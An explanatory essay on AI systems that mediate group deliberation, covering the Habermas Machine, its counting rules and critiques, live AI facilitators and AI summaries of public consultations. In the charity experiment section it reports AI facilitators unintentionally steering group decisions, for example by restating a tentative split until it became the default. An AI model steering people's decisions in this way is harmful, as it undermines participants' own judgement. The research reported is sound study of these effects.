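DeepMind moved from scores to rankings because adding scores assumes that one person's 7 means the same as another's and rewards people who exaggerate. But rankings discard useful information, such as the fact that residents 1 to 3 like B almost as much as A. They also let one wrong prediction change the result of a close contest. If the reward model wrongly predicted that resident 3 preferred B to A, B would win.

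Chooi and colleagues propose a way to protect minorities without comparing scores. It relies on the proportional veto core, an idea from voting theory that Moulin introduced in 1981. A set of members can block a statement if the share of statements they all prefer to it is greater than the share of people outside the set. Larger sets therefore need a smaller share of preferred statements to block one.

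In the example, residents 4 and 5 make up 40% of the group, so they can block A if they both prefer more than 60% of the statements to it. They prefer B and C, which are 67% of the statements, so they block it. Residents 1 to 3 make up 60% of the group, so their threshold is more than 40%, and they block C because they prefer A and B to it. Nobody can block B, because residents 1 to 3 prefer only A to it, residents 4 and 5 prefer only C, and one statement in three is below both thresholds. B is the only statement left, although the rule uses only rankings.

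This solution also has a weakness, because someone must decide which statements count as the full set. If the machine wrote ten versions of A, residents 1 to 3 could block everything else much more easily. Chooi and colleagues define the set by what a particular language model tends to write, and they accept that voters must find this model broadly acceptable. The DeepMind team chose the Schulze method partly to avoid such problems, because adding exact copies of a statement does not change the method's result. Chooi and colleagues respond with a case in which a model produces 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze method selects it.

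Such cases may be uncommon. Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between counting rules in average approval or in the approval of the least satisfied member. If a model writes all 16 drafts to please everyone, most of them may resemble B, and the choice of rule would then make little difference. The simulations by Chooi and colleagues fit this explanation. The Schulze method could pick statements that a sizeable minority would have strong grounds to block, but statements that language models wrote specifically to find common ground usually did well by the veto standard, unless the model was poorly matched to the population. All the voters in those simulations were invented personas. The rule still matters most when a group is sharply divided, which is also when people are most likely to ask for a mediator.

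All these rules also leave out how much each person stands to lose, a problem Spang and Coeckelbergh take up in *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*. Resident 4 might give A the lowest score because a full closure would cut off the pharmacy, while resident 5 gives it the same score because of a favourite parking space. Giving resident 4's vote more weight seems fair, but the machine or its organisers would then have to judge whose stakes are higher, and the residents may disagree about that as much as they disagree about cars.

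### What the experiments found

In 56% of comparisons, participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by people acting as mediators. They also rated the machine's statements as more informative, clearer and less biased. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, participants thought the machine presented the majority position better, but the two kinds of statement did not differ significantly in how well they included the minority.

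The 56% figure is a modest win, since 50% would mean no preference. Writing quality might explain part of it, because language models produce tidy prose, and people may prefer that whether or not the content represents them better. Bakker and colleagues did not know exactly why people preferred the predecessor's statements, but mentioned better writing as a possibility. The comparison also covers only part of a human mediator's job. A good facilitator would normally talk to the five residents and hear them talk to each other, whereas these mediators had to write a statement from paragraphs. Speed is probably the more important result for organisers, since the human mediators needed several minutes for each statement and the machine needed seconds.

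Participants approved more of the statements revised in response to critiques than of the originals, even after the researchers controlled for the extra time and effort people had put in. Groups were also less divided after using the machine than before, whereas unmediated discussions did not reduce disagreement, so it is unlikely that people converged merely because they had thought about the question for longer.

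It is harder to say whether convergence was an improvement. A resident who moves towards the group after reading its statement may have read a good argument for the first time or just noticed which view was more popular. The team tested whether slanted statements had shifted people's beliefs in the same direction and found no statistical relationship. In surveys afterwards, participants said they almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view and usually felt they had affected the outcome. These answers are reassuring about pressure that people notice, but participants may have missed subtler influence, and the students at Yale might have given similar answers about moderators who nodded.

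Minorities gained influence between the two rounds. The researchers turned each opinion and each winning statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and used these to estimate how much each member's opinion contributed to the statement. Majorities and minorities had weight in proportion to their size when the statement was based on opinions alone, but minorities had more than their proportional share after the critiques. A likely reason is that people who dislike a draft have more to say about what is wrong with it.

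Whether this makes the machine fairer depends on the sense of neutrality. The revised statements are less neutral between persons, since each member of the minority counts for more, but they come closer to treating the two positions alike. Embeddings might also overstate a person's influence. The statement on speed limits uses much of the second person's language about fuel and pollution, so an embedding might credit that person with substantial influence even though the statement omits the proposal. Chooi and colleagues also point out that the result is an average over many groups and guarantees nothing to the minority in any one of them.

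The team then repeated the test in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people who mirrored the British population. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), which reuses the data, describes the assembly. The Sortition Foundation, an organisation that selects people by lot, recruited the members by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023. Every group considered the same nine questions, which earlier participants had rated as important.

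The main findings held up. On some topics, different groups also shifted their views in the same direction. This could mean that the better reasons favored one side, and that people found them once they had read one another's views. But the same model served every group, and a slight bias in it would have produced the same pattern. The team's check for slanted statements makes bias a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

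### What the machine does not check

The Habermas Machine does not check whether the claims in a statement are true. Its makers deliberately focused on combining opinions fairly rather than judging their substance. Bakker and colleagues had similarly warned that the predecessor's statements could mislead, even though they looked broadly accurate when the team read them. An example description in *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) says that the system does not inform participants and is meant for people who are already informed.

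The experiments tested the machine without the preparatory stage that is supposed to come before it. The virtual assembly left out the expert testimony and fact-finding of a real citizens' assembly, so its members had only what they already knew and what they read in the group statements.

Suppose resident 4 writes that a similar closure elsewhere halved shop takings, and the machine drafts the sentence "We recognise that closures can cost shops half their trade, so we want a trial first." Supporters of the closure may accept this as a sensible concession, and opponents will welcome it. The group could correct the error in the critique round, but only if one of the five knows the figure is wrong. Otherwise, one person's unsourced claim appears in the name of the whole group, and a councillor who reads the statement cannot tell where it came from.

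The machine also does not check why people approve, so it cannot distinguish what Habermas would call an agreement from a bargain. It does not test whether a statement is informative enough to be useful, either. Tessler and colleagues found the statements informative in groups of up to five, but they warn that training for approval in much larger groups could produce short, bland ones. For example, nobody would object to "We want a town centre that works for everyone", but the council would learn nothing from it.

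### Is agreement the right goal?

Palomo Hernández argues that the machine is designed as if agreement were necessary. A deliberation can succeed by showing that two sides have irreconcilable positions, but the machine cannot end with that finding, and a session without agreement would look like a failure. He reads Habermas as asking people to be open to agreement when they argue, without making agreement the purpose. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar objection from Volpe.

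The danger may be slightly different from the one he describes. The machine always returns a winning statement, even if the group does not agree with it. The predecessor failed to find anything that everyone could accept in most of the divided rounds, and in the invented example the Schulze method returns A over the strong objections of two people. A reader who sees only a text beginning "We support" will not know about these disagreements. Publishing the members' ratings next to each statement would help a great deal and take no extra effort.

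Tessler and colleagues reply in their 2026 paper that common ground is broader than consensus. It covers whatever people accept for the purposes of a conversation, including a statement of the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". They also describe the machine's outputs as proposals for people to criticise, revise or reject, never as binding policies. A human facilitator could edit its drafts before the group sees them.

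This would answer much of the criticism, but it remains hypothetical. The statements in the 2024 experiments were mostly written as shared beliefs, and nobody has shown that training for approval produces good accounts of disagreement. It might, because each side tends to like a text that states its position accurately, but it might also favour a vague "we" if people enjoy reading that their group is united. Tessler and colleagues mention "meta-consensus" as another possible result, by which they mean accepting an outcome because the process was fair. Dryzek and Niemeyer's sense of the word, agreement about what divides the members, is more useful to a drafter.

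Some of Palomo Hernández's other points are weaker. He calls the machine's approach to fairness utilitarian, but that describes the averaging rule in the 2022 predecessor better than the rankings that replaced it. His complaint about the agenda applies more to the experiments than to the tool, since, as he acknowledges, a group could use the machine on a question of its own. In the experiments, a language model generated the questions from a list that the designers had written, and the designers removed any they thought likely to provoke extreme or offensive answers. He notes that one question on the list asked whether to "further increase" corporate taxes, which suggests that they have already gone up. The example shows that a fair drafting process can still begin from a slanted question.

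### A deliberation in which nobody meets

Palomo Hernández's most serious objection is that the participants never argue with one another. They write, rank, criticise and rank again alone, so nobody has to defend a claim to someone who doubts it, and nobody can ask a follow-up question. He says that if a participant's opinion changes, the cause is a text that an algorithm predicted people would accept, rather than an exchange of reasons between equals.

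That description is slightly too harsh, because the machine's text contains other members' reasons and critiques respond to them. But the exchange is limited. Resident 1 cannot ask resident 4 which town lost half its trade, and resident 4 cannot explain that the real worry is a long walk to the pharmacy unless this was already in the opening paragraph or they think to raise it in a critique.

In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra regards deliberation as a social process in which people develop trust, empathy and respect, often because of the friction that the machine removes. The 2024 study measured agreement and endorsement but not how participants' attitudes towards each other changed, so Sætra argues that we cannot tell whether the machine resolved any tension or only found wording that hid it. He also worries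 that people who see the machine as neutral will examine its statements less critically, and may judge the same sentence differently depending on whether they think a person or a machine wrote it.

Tessler and colleagues concede that trust and empathy are harder to build when participants do not meet in person, and that a policy people support on paper may fail if they do not trust one another enough to carry it out. They defend keeping participants apart on three grounds. People may be more honest when nobody is watching and their views can stay anonymous. Participants reported learning about other viewpoints and enjoying the process. Finally, a decision usually affects many more people than could meet, so the benefits of meeting in person have to be weighed against leaving others out.

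When residents write alone, nobody can interrupt them, and the others judge their reasons without knowing their sex, accent or job. This removes some of the inequalities that worried Sanders. But writing has its own inequalities, and Bakker and colleagues worried that confident or authoritative writers might have more influence over the statement.

The second point only partly answers Sætra, because people can learn that a view exists without coming to respect those who hold it. Residents who will never meet again and only need to tell the council what they think may lose little by working separately. But the activists and fundamentalist Christians in Colorado needed months of meetings, and fifteen minutes of writing to a machine would probably not have replaced those meetings.

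Researchers could settle part of this dispute with an experiment that nobody seems to have run. Some groups would use the machine alone, some would talk with a human facilitator, and some would do both, with the machine's draft as the starting point for the conversation. The researchers would measure respect and trust as well as agreement, then check a few months later whether the members still agreed with what they had signed.

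### What has followed

The machine has attracted far more discussion than use. Palomo Hernández noted in 2025 that DeepMind had not released it to the public and that only its designers had tested it. The original team also ran the virtual assembly, which was a replication. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues still call it an open question whether people would take part in good faith when a real political decision depended on the result.

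Other researchers have mostly worked on the choice of statement. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) builds a statement piece by piece, looking for wording that suits the least satisfied member, and compares the results with the Habermas Machine's on the same opinions. In the example above, this approach would favour B. It measures satisfaction by perplexity, which is how unlikely a text is according to a language model, here calculated from each member's point of view. This is easier than asking people, but it may favour statements that sound like a member's opinion over ones the member would accept.

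Tessler and colleagues are more interested in scale, and imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among the ten tables in each of ten clusters, and finally among the clusters. People could inspect the statement at every level, which would make the process easier to check than a single summary of 1,000 opinions.

Following the majority at each stage could misrepresent the group. A view held by only 216 of 1,000 residents could become the final statement if it had six supporters at each of six tables in each of six clusters. Seating people at random makes this very unlikely, but a minority of three in ten, spread evenly, could lose at every table and be absent from all later stages. Counting rules that protect minorities matter more with each added level, and some researchers would avoid the problem by reporting several statements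 instead of one.

*Habermolt* (2026) starts from a different limit, which is people's attention. An AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but people still have to read the drafts, respond to them and come back for the next round. Its solution is to give people AI representatives that deliberate on their behalf. The Habermas Machine already predicts how group members would vote, but it then collects their actual votes. If representatives also write the opinions and critiques, a resident's own yes or no to the final text is the only safeguard left, and it is a much weaker one if the resident has not followed the argument that led to the text.

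## What happens when an AI runs a live discussion?

People using the Habermas Machine write alone, but in a live discussion they interrupt, ask follow-up questions and change the subject. A mediator has seconds to decide whether to step in. AI systems for live discussion differ in how much of what people hear or read comes from the machine. Some only manage turns and the agenda, some write messages to the whole group, and some help one participant in private.

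### Managing turns and the agenda

Stanford's online deliberation platform replaces the human moderator of a deliberative poll with software. About ten people join a video call and work through a list of proposals, each with initial arguments for and against. To speak, a participant joins a queue and gets 45 seconds. The platform nudges people who have not taken part, intervenes when someone uses uncivil language and transcribes the discussion almost immediately. It also helps the group pick its two most important questions for a later session with experts.

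The software polls participants on whether they have discussed a proposal enough and covered both sides, rather than deciding for them when a topic is finished, so *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025), by Fishkin and others, calls the platform "AI-assisted" and not AI-facilitated. The design suits Pettit's ideal of non-domination, because everyone can check the rules and the group controls its own pace. A queue also makes it harder to interrupt people. But the rules don't require anyone to respond to a speaker, and a group can choose to move on before its minority has finished. Speaking turns of 45 seconds also give the disabled resident little time to describe a trip to the pharmacy.

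In *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (2023), Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues evaluated the platform in a Japanese deliberative poll. It performed about as well as an earlier in-person event on a very similar topic, and they found preliminary evidence that men and women took part more equally. However, the two events differed in other ways besides the moderator, and the researchers were assessing their own platform.

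In a larger test in 2021, 962 Americans used the platform in 104 groups to discuss climate and energy. A separate sample of 661 people answered essentially the same survey without deliberating. The people who deliberated changed their views significantly on 66 of 72 questions, almost always towards doing more about climate change. On many issues, Republican support for action rose from around 35% to 55% or more, while Democrats became more favourable to new nuclear plants.

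The effects may have lasted. A year later, participants who thought climate was important to their vote were more likely than other participants to want Democrats to control Congress. This link hardly existed in the control group. Among people who did not think climate was important, participants were less likely than non-participants to want Democratic control. Fishkin and his coauthors conclude that deliberation helped people connect their policy views with their votes.

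These results reflect the whole event, including its balanced briefing material and expert panels. The control group did not deliberate, so the comparison cannot show whether human moderators would have done better or worse than the software.

### The Finnish Citizens' Parliament

In November 2023, researchers in Finland compared human and automated moderation by having 671 randomly selected Finns discuss four citizens' initiatives, two on drugs and two on fuel. According to Samforsk's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), this was the first national deliberation organised by FutuDem, a research centre at Åbo Akademi University. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three settings: a face-to-face meeting with a human moderator, a Zoom meeting with a human moderator, or an online platform with automated moderation. In every setting people met in groups of about ten, received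 the same kind of briefing and could question experts.

Grönlund and Herne report in *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode* that participants in all three settings learned about the issues, became less polarised and changed their opinions in the same direction. The amount of change differed only slightly between settings. Lovio reports in *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament* that support grew for legalising cannabis and for an experiment in permitting drug use, but fell for easing fuel tax and for lifting the excise duty on diesel. Herne told Lovio that automated moderation was considerably cheaper.

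This is good evidence that software can take over a moderator's routine work. It is weaker evidence that the choice of moderator makes no difference, because each setting had only about 22 groups, too few to detect a small effect reliably. The reported outcomes are also mainly opinions and knowledge, which briefing material and experts can change regardless of how the discussion goes. A later paper by Backström, Grönlund and colleagues, *The Influence of Deliberative Mini-Public Participation on the Development of Civic Virtues*, examines attitudes such as political trust and perspective-taking, where a human moderator might matter more.

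The experiment also bears on the common suspicion that moderators' own politics sway participants in deliberative polls. Fishkin, Grönlund and colleagues hypothesised that opinions would become more progressive, and a critic might attribute such a shift to the moderators. But the software only manages turns, so it has no view on cannabis to pass on, and opinions in its groups moved the same way. If anything other than good arguments swayed these participants, the briefing material or the choice of experts is a more likely cause than the moderators' politics.

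### Facilitators that speak

A system that writes its own messages can ask for reasons, point out overlaps and invite a reply to an ignored question. It can also influence the decision more directly. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, tested such systems on 879 people who discussed by text, in groups of three, how to divide money between charities.

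Each group completed three rounds, each with three charities from a list of nine. Members individually chose how to split money among the charities, talked for five minutes, and then chose again. Google DeepMind, where the researchers work, donated $7,200 based on the final choices, giving more weight to groups that agreed more.

The first study, with 204 people, compared three models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini. All had the same short instruction to help the group explore its options and move towards consensus on an exact split. The second study, with 675 people, used only Gemini. Every group had one round without a facilitator and one with each of two facilitation strategies:

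- The summarising facilitator restated people's views and named points of agreement and contrast. Its instructions told it not to suggest allocations or add arguments.
- The principles-based facilitator looked for six problems, including a silent member, agreement without reasons, and people who gave their own views without responding to anyone else's. Its instructions told it to speak only when it saw one of them.

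The second study produced these averages.

| | No facilitator | Summarising | Principles-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in agreement (0–100 scale) | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Participants' messages per round | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality (variance in messages per person) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| Satisfied with the outcome (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Felt heard and understood (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

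In the charity experiment, neither facilitator increased agreement significantly. Agreement could hardly rise, because at least half the groups without a facilitator already ended with the maximum score. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), the task had a correct answer, and 56.5% of groups with an AI facilitator found it, compared with 32.6% of groups without one. The charity experiment could not detect this benefit because there is no correct way to divide money between good causes.

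Participants still preferred having a facilitator when they looked back over the three rounds. Those who said they cared how the money was divided were especially unlikely to prefer the round without one. People who liked the summarising facilitator mostly praised its recaps, while those who liked the principles-based one mostly praised its questions. The next most common reason in both groups was inclusion, for example that the facilitator "made sure everyone was heard".

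Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", because participation did not become more equal. The principles-based facilitator chose the strategy of inviting quiet members 252 times in 225 rounds, although it did not always send a message after choosing a strategy. The distribution of messages barely changed.

The evidence that people felt more included is limited, because it comes from comments by those who preferred a facilitator (90 about the summarising one and 106 about the principles-based one). Straight after each round, people felt about as heard without a facilitator as with one. Many participants therefore seem to have credited the facilitator with an inclusiveness that the group already had. This is a problem for anyone who evaluates a facilitator by asking people whether it included them.

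*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) describes a recurring "perception-measurement gap" in studies of live AI facilitators, citing its own experiment and an earlier one. Message counts cannot settle whether a facilitator made a difference, because it might leave everyone's share of the conversation unchanged and still get the others to take a quiet member's one suggestion seriously. To find out, researchers would have to trace which suggestions the others took up.

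### How restating a proposal could change a decision

The facilitators also seem to have changed where some of the money went. In the second study, groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the principles-based facilitator than without one, and 3.8 points less with the summarising facilitator. An equal split would give each charity 33%, so the larger shift is about a sixth of that share. In the first study, groups with Gemini gave more to an animal welfare charity than groups without a facilitator.

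Parisi and colleagues suggest that when a facilitator restates one person's unusual proposal, the proposal becomes an anchor, a number that later suggestions stay close to, and looks more legitimate because the facilitator has repeated it. This can happen without anyone intending it, even if the facilitator follows an instruction never to suggest a figure of its own.

One of their transcripts shows how it might work. Three people were dividing money between two animal charities and one for orphans. One proposed 40/40/20. Another had chosen 50/50/0 but added, "I can definitely change". The facilitator, Gemini, restated both splits. After the first person said 50/50/0 would be fine too, Gemini presented it as the proposed split and asked whether anyone wanted to argue for a small share for the orphans. It then asked members by name to confirm until all three had agreed to give the orphans nothing.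 The group might have chosen this split anyway, since all three preferred animals, but a tentative figure had become the default within about a minute.

The same thing could happen in the town-centre meeting. Suppose one resident says, "maybe close it six days a week, I don't know", and the facilitator's next recap begins, "We have a proposal for six days." The residents may then discuss whether to make it five days instead, although most of them had been thinking of closing it at weekends.

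Anchoring is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it comes mostly from reading transcripts. Restating unusual proposals should raise a charity's share when those proposals are high and lower it when they are low, so this alone does not explain why one charity lost money with both facilitators. The researchers found larger shifts for charities where people's choices varied more. That fits anchoring, but chance would produce the same pattern, because an average of widely scattered numbers is less stable.

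The researchers describe their analyses of steering and conversation as exploratory, and they chose the number of participants to measure agreement, not these effects. With nine charities and two facilitators, they also had 18 comparisons, and the largest of 18 differences will usually overstate the true effect. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the Global Fund for Women result, since it would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand such comparisons. I am more confident that the facilitators can shift an allocation than I am in the 5.5-point figure or the explanation given for it. A direct test of that explanation would randomly vary whether the facilitator repeats people's numbers.

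The experiment had no human facilitators. Parisi and colleagues explain that professionals are too expensive for five-minute meetings and rarely attend them, so the realistic alternative to an AI is no facilitator. That reasoning is fair for a quick committee vote, but a citizens' assembly would normally have human facilitators, and the study did not test whether they would steer the discussion less than an AI. A person who recaps a discussion also has to choose which proposals to repeat. The Yale experiment showed that human moderators can move a vote when they take sides on purpose, but it did not measure their unintentional influence.

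Designers could reduce the risk by having the facilitator list every proposal or none, in random order, and mark the ones whose proposers were unsure about them. The facilitator could also add arguments that nobody has made, as the system in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) does. The discussion would then depend less on what the first few speakers happened to say, but the AI would choose some of the content itself, which gives it a more obvious way to steer the discussion.

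### Helping one person at a time

An AI can also improve a discussion without addressing the group. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which pairs of Americans who disagreed about gun regulation chatted online. In some pairs, one person received help from GPT-3, a language model now several generations old. At intervals, the system held back a message the person had written and offered three alternatives. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was simply more polite. The writer could send or edit any of these, or keep the original.

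In October 2022, 1,574 people took part in the experiment. They accepted about two-thirds of the suggested rewordings, which changed the tone of messages but not their topics. When someone received at least one suggestion, their partner rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher for feeling understood and respected. The partner also scored 2.5 points higher on "democratic reciprocity", meaning willingness to respect political opponents and consider their views. The gain in reciprocity was about 6 points in conversations long enough for all four planned suggestions.

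The AI caused no additional change in views on guns, consistent with Argyle and colleagues' aim of improving conversations without persuading anyone. When they contacted participants again almost three months later, they found no remaining benefits.

It is harder to tell whether the AI's suggestions meet Habermas's condition of sincerity. If someone clicks on a sentence such as "I can see you care a lot about this issue", the partner may feel understood by someone who has not understood them. We cannot rule this out from the main measure, which records how the partner felt. But the people who received the suggestions also became more willing to respect their opponents, by about as much as their partners did, which would be surprising if they had only been sending polite phrases they did not mean.

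The chatbot in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* works before the discussion starts and leaves people to write their own messages. In this experiment, published in October 2026, 1,173 Americans read a short factual briefing on one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters. For the next seven minutes, some talked with the chatbot, which asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason, while others answered similar questions alone in writing and the rest watched an unrelated video. Participants then discussed the policy for ten minutes in groups of three, with no AI present.

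The researchers scored each message for qualities such as giving reasons, respecting counterarguments and looking for agreement. About 62% of groups that had used the chatbot scored above the typical video group. If the chatbot had no effect, the figure would be 50%. The researchers found this benefit in groups whose members disagreed, but not in groups where everyone started on the same side. Written reflection did not improve the discussion, and it left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did.

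The language model that ran the reflection chats also scored the messages, so it could have favoured the style of reasoning it had encouraged. The researchers reduced this concern by rescoring every message with a different model and comparing the scores for a sample of 108 messages with human ratings. Both sets of ratings agreed fairly well with the original scores overall, but the human ratings hardly agreed with them on whether a message showed respect for the groups a policy would affect.

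The chatbot changed when people revised their opinions more than how much they revised them.

| | Chatbot | Written reflection | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Average change before the discussion (7-point scale) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average change from start to finish | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Narrowing of the gap between a group's most extreme members | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

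People who had used the chatbot reconsidered their opinions earlier, then changed them less while talking to the others. By the end, people in all three conditions had moved by similar amounts and in the same direction, so the chatbot probably did not push people towards one side. Opinions within groups converged most in the chatbot condition, and the researchers suggest that the chatbot may prepare people to build consensus. But they don't report testing whether the differences in convergence between conditions exceed chance, so the ordering in the last row may mean little.

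The earlier timing could matter for steering even though the total change was the same. When a resident changes their mind during the town-centre meeting, the others hear what persuaded them and can object. If all twelve talk to the same chatbot beforehand, a slight lean in its questions could affect all of them, and nobody would see what it asked the others. Organisers could publish the chatbot's instructions, as the researchers did, and let participants share their chats if they wish.

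### Why satisfaction is a poor measure of facilitation

Many people are reluctant to join a discussion run by AI, so it is encouraging that those who tried it in the charity experiment liked it. But training an AI on participants' preferences could make it a worse facilitator. The first charity study, which compared three models with the same instructions, shows how.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
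|---|---|---|---|
| Words by the AI per round | 226 | 539 | 579 |
| Participants' messages per round | 12.4 | 10.3 | 10.9 |
| Felt heard and understood (out of 5) | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Thought the AI made the discussion more productive (out of 5) | 3.1 | 4.1 | 4.2 |

Participants liked Haiku least. It wrote less than half as much as the other two models, but its groups wrote more messages of their own and felt slightly more heard, though the differences in feeling heard are small and may be due to chance. Productivity ratings differed much more and were higher for the models that wrote most. People may reasonably think that a facilitator that says little is doing little, but training a model on that judgement would make it talk too much.

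A mechanical measure such as equal participation can mislead too. The variance in messages per person falls when everyone writes less, even if each person's share stays the same. This variance was 2.51 with Haiku and 1.75 with Gemini, but participants also wrote 17% fewer messages with Gemini. If each person in Haiku's groups had written 17% fewer messages, the variance would have dropped to about 1.73. Gemini may therefore have made people quieter without making their shares any more equal. Measuring each person's share of the group's messages would avoid this problem.

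The charity experiment also tested a narrower aim than full facilitation. All the facilitators had instructions to help groups reach consensus, and the payment rule gave participants a reason to agree. In one transcript, GPT-5 mini opened with three ready-made splits, averaged the numbers people typed and prompted them to accept the result. When one participant asked for "40-40-20" and then specified "20 for rainforest", the model entered 40 for the rainforest in its next average. Time ran out before the group agreed. The model followed its instructions to seek an exact split, but it did little to help the three participants understand why they disagreed.

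Equal voice, reason-giving and mutual understanding are different goals, and a system can advance one without the others. Stanford's queue helps share out speaking time, GPT-3's rephrasing made people feel understood, and the reflection chatbot improved the reasons people gave. Developers therefore need a separate measure for each goal. For voice, they could count how often each person speaks and how often others respond to that person's points. For reasons, they could have human raters check whether speakers answer objections. For understanding, they could ask each participant to describe an opponent's view and then ask the opponent whether the description is accurate, which is harder to fake than a feeling of being understood.

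A group might share its time equally, reason well and understand one another, and still divide the money differently because of which points the facilitator repeated. Researchers can detect this steering only by comparing the decisions of similar groups under different facilitators, including human ones. They also need to test the mediator's tasks separately. Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, in *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes*, have designed an experiment with about 400 Finnish students that varies the use of AI for learning about an issue separately from its use for combining people's views.

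Satisfaction still matters, because people who dislike a process may leave it or reject its result, but it works better as a minimum requirement than as a goal to maximise. For the town-centre meeting, I would start with software that manages the queue and asks the group when to move on, and offer private reflection beforehand to anyone who wants it. I would let the AI write to the whole group only to ask questions or point out that someone has not had an answer. If the residents wanted a recap of their proposals, one of them could give it and the others correct it on the spot.

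## Can an AI summary represent everyone who took part?

When twelve residents meet, they can correct a recap on the spot because each of them heard the whole discussion. If 1,200 residents send written comments for an AI system to summarise, probably no person will read them all. Each contributor can look for their own point in the summary but cannot tell whether it treats the other 1,199 contributors fairly. Organisers therefore have to decide beforehand what counts as a faithful summary and test the system against that standard.

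### How Polis finds agreement from votes

Polis, an open-source consultation platform from 2012, handles part of this problem by having participants judge each other's contributions. Participants see one statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of up to 140 characters but can't reply to each other directly. Taiwan used Polis to consult on how to regulate Uber, and Aufstehen, a left-wing German movement, used it with more than 33,000 participants.

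Polis stores the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It then uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which votes differ most, to draw a two-dimensional map that places people who vote alike close together. A clustering method divides the people on the map into groups. Finally, Polis looks for what *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* calls "group informed consensus", meaning statements that people in every group would probably approve.

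Suppose 100 residents vote, and Polis finds one group of 60 who mostly favour closing the centre to cars and another of 40 who mostly do not.

| Statement | Group of 60 | Group of 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Close the centre all year." | 57 agree (95%) | 2 agree (5%) | 59 |
| "Disabled people must be able to reach the pharmacy by car." | 33 agree (55%) | 24 agree (60%) | 57 |

The first statement has more support overall, but only the second has majority support in both groups. One person may have written the second statement, and without the votes nobody would have known that 56 others agreed with it.

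This depends on people seeing the statement. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, studied 119 Polis conversations and found that in the more open-ended ones, the median participant voted on only 15% of the available statements. Polis chooses what to show next by a weighted draw that favours statements people agree with and penalises those they pass on. By the formula Gelauff gives, if the first five voters pass on a statement, its weight is 1,296 times smaller than if all five had agreed, other things being equal. Residents who have never had trouble walking to the pharmacy might well pass. (A software bug made the draw roughly uniform from March 2025 to July 2026, but the formula now applies again.)

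The organisers also affect the result. They wrote a median of 23 opening statements per conversation and rejected nearly half of the statements that participants submitted. Some of the rejected statements may have been duplicates or off topic. Polis doesn't tell participants whether a moderator rejected their statements. The map also generally leaves out anyone who casts fewer than seven votes, so a resident who came to make one point and left may not appear on it.

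Even the number of groups depends partly on the software. Polis sorts participants into two to five groups, so it cannot show that the public forms a single group. It also starts each new calculation from the previous one, so the order of events can affect the result. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes from scratch, the number of groups matched Polis's in 70 of 112 conversations, was higher in 33 and was lower in nine. Gelauff does not claim that the new groupings are better, but recommends that organisers analyse the complete data themselves once voting ends. A claim that a town is split into two camps needs at least that much checking.

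### What a language model adds

Polis counts votes on statements but does not analyse what the statements say. Tessler and colleagues point out that such platforms have limited ability to process what people write and may miss the reasoning behind it. A language model can read whole paragraphs, identify when 40 people have made the same point in different words, and write a report that a councillor can read in ten minutes.

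According to *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023), Small and colleagues (2023), from the group behind Polis, saw uses for language models in sorting statements by topic, moderating them, choosing which to show, identifying consensus, predicting votes and summarising. They also discussed the risks, but did not propose a specific method for summarising or test one systematically. Commercial and open-source tools now do much of this work. For example, Dembrane's Echo transcribes conversations and drafts reports on them, and GoVocal's Insights tool analyses comments on the company's consultation platform.

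The main risk is that a fluent report is harder to check than a vote count. Anyone with the data can confirm that 57 of 100 people agreed with the statement about the pharmacy. But a model can write that "residents broadly want a balanced approach" when no vote or comment supports it. Predicted votes carry a similar risk, because a report could present the model's guesses as the actual votes of people who never saw the statement. A safer report would attach the relevant statements and vote counts to each claim and clearly label predictions.

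### Three meanings of faithful representation

A summary can represent people in proportion to their numbers, cover every distinct argument, or give extra weight to those most affected by the decision. The table shows how a 600-word summary would treat the disabled resident's question about access under each rule, first for the original meeting and then for a consultation in which it is the only one of 1,200 comments to mention access.

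| Rule | 12 residents | 1,200 comments |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to numbers | 50 words | Half a word, so in practice nothing |
| Every distinct argument | A clear statement of the problem | The same statement |
| Extra weight for those most affected | A prominent place, and perhaps a request that the council reply | The same, if the system recognises what is at stake |

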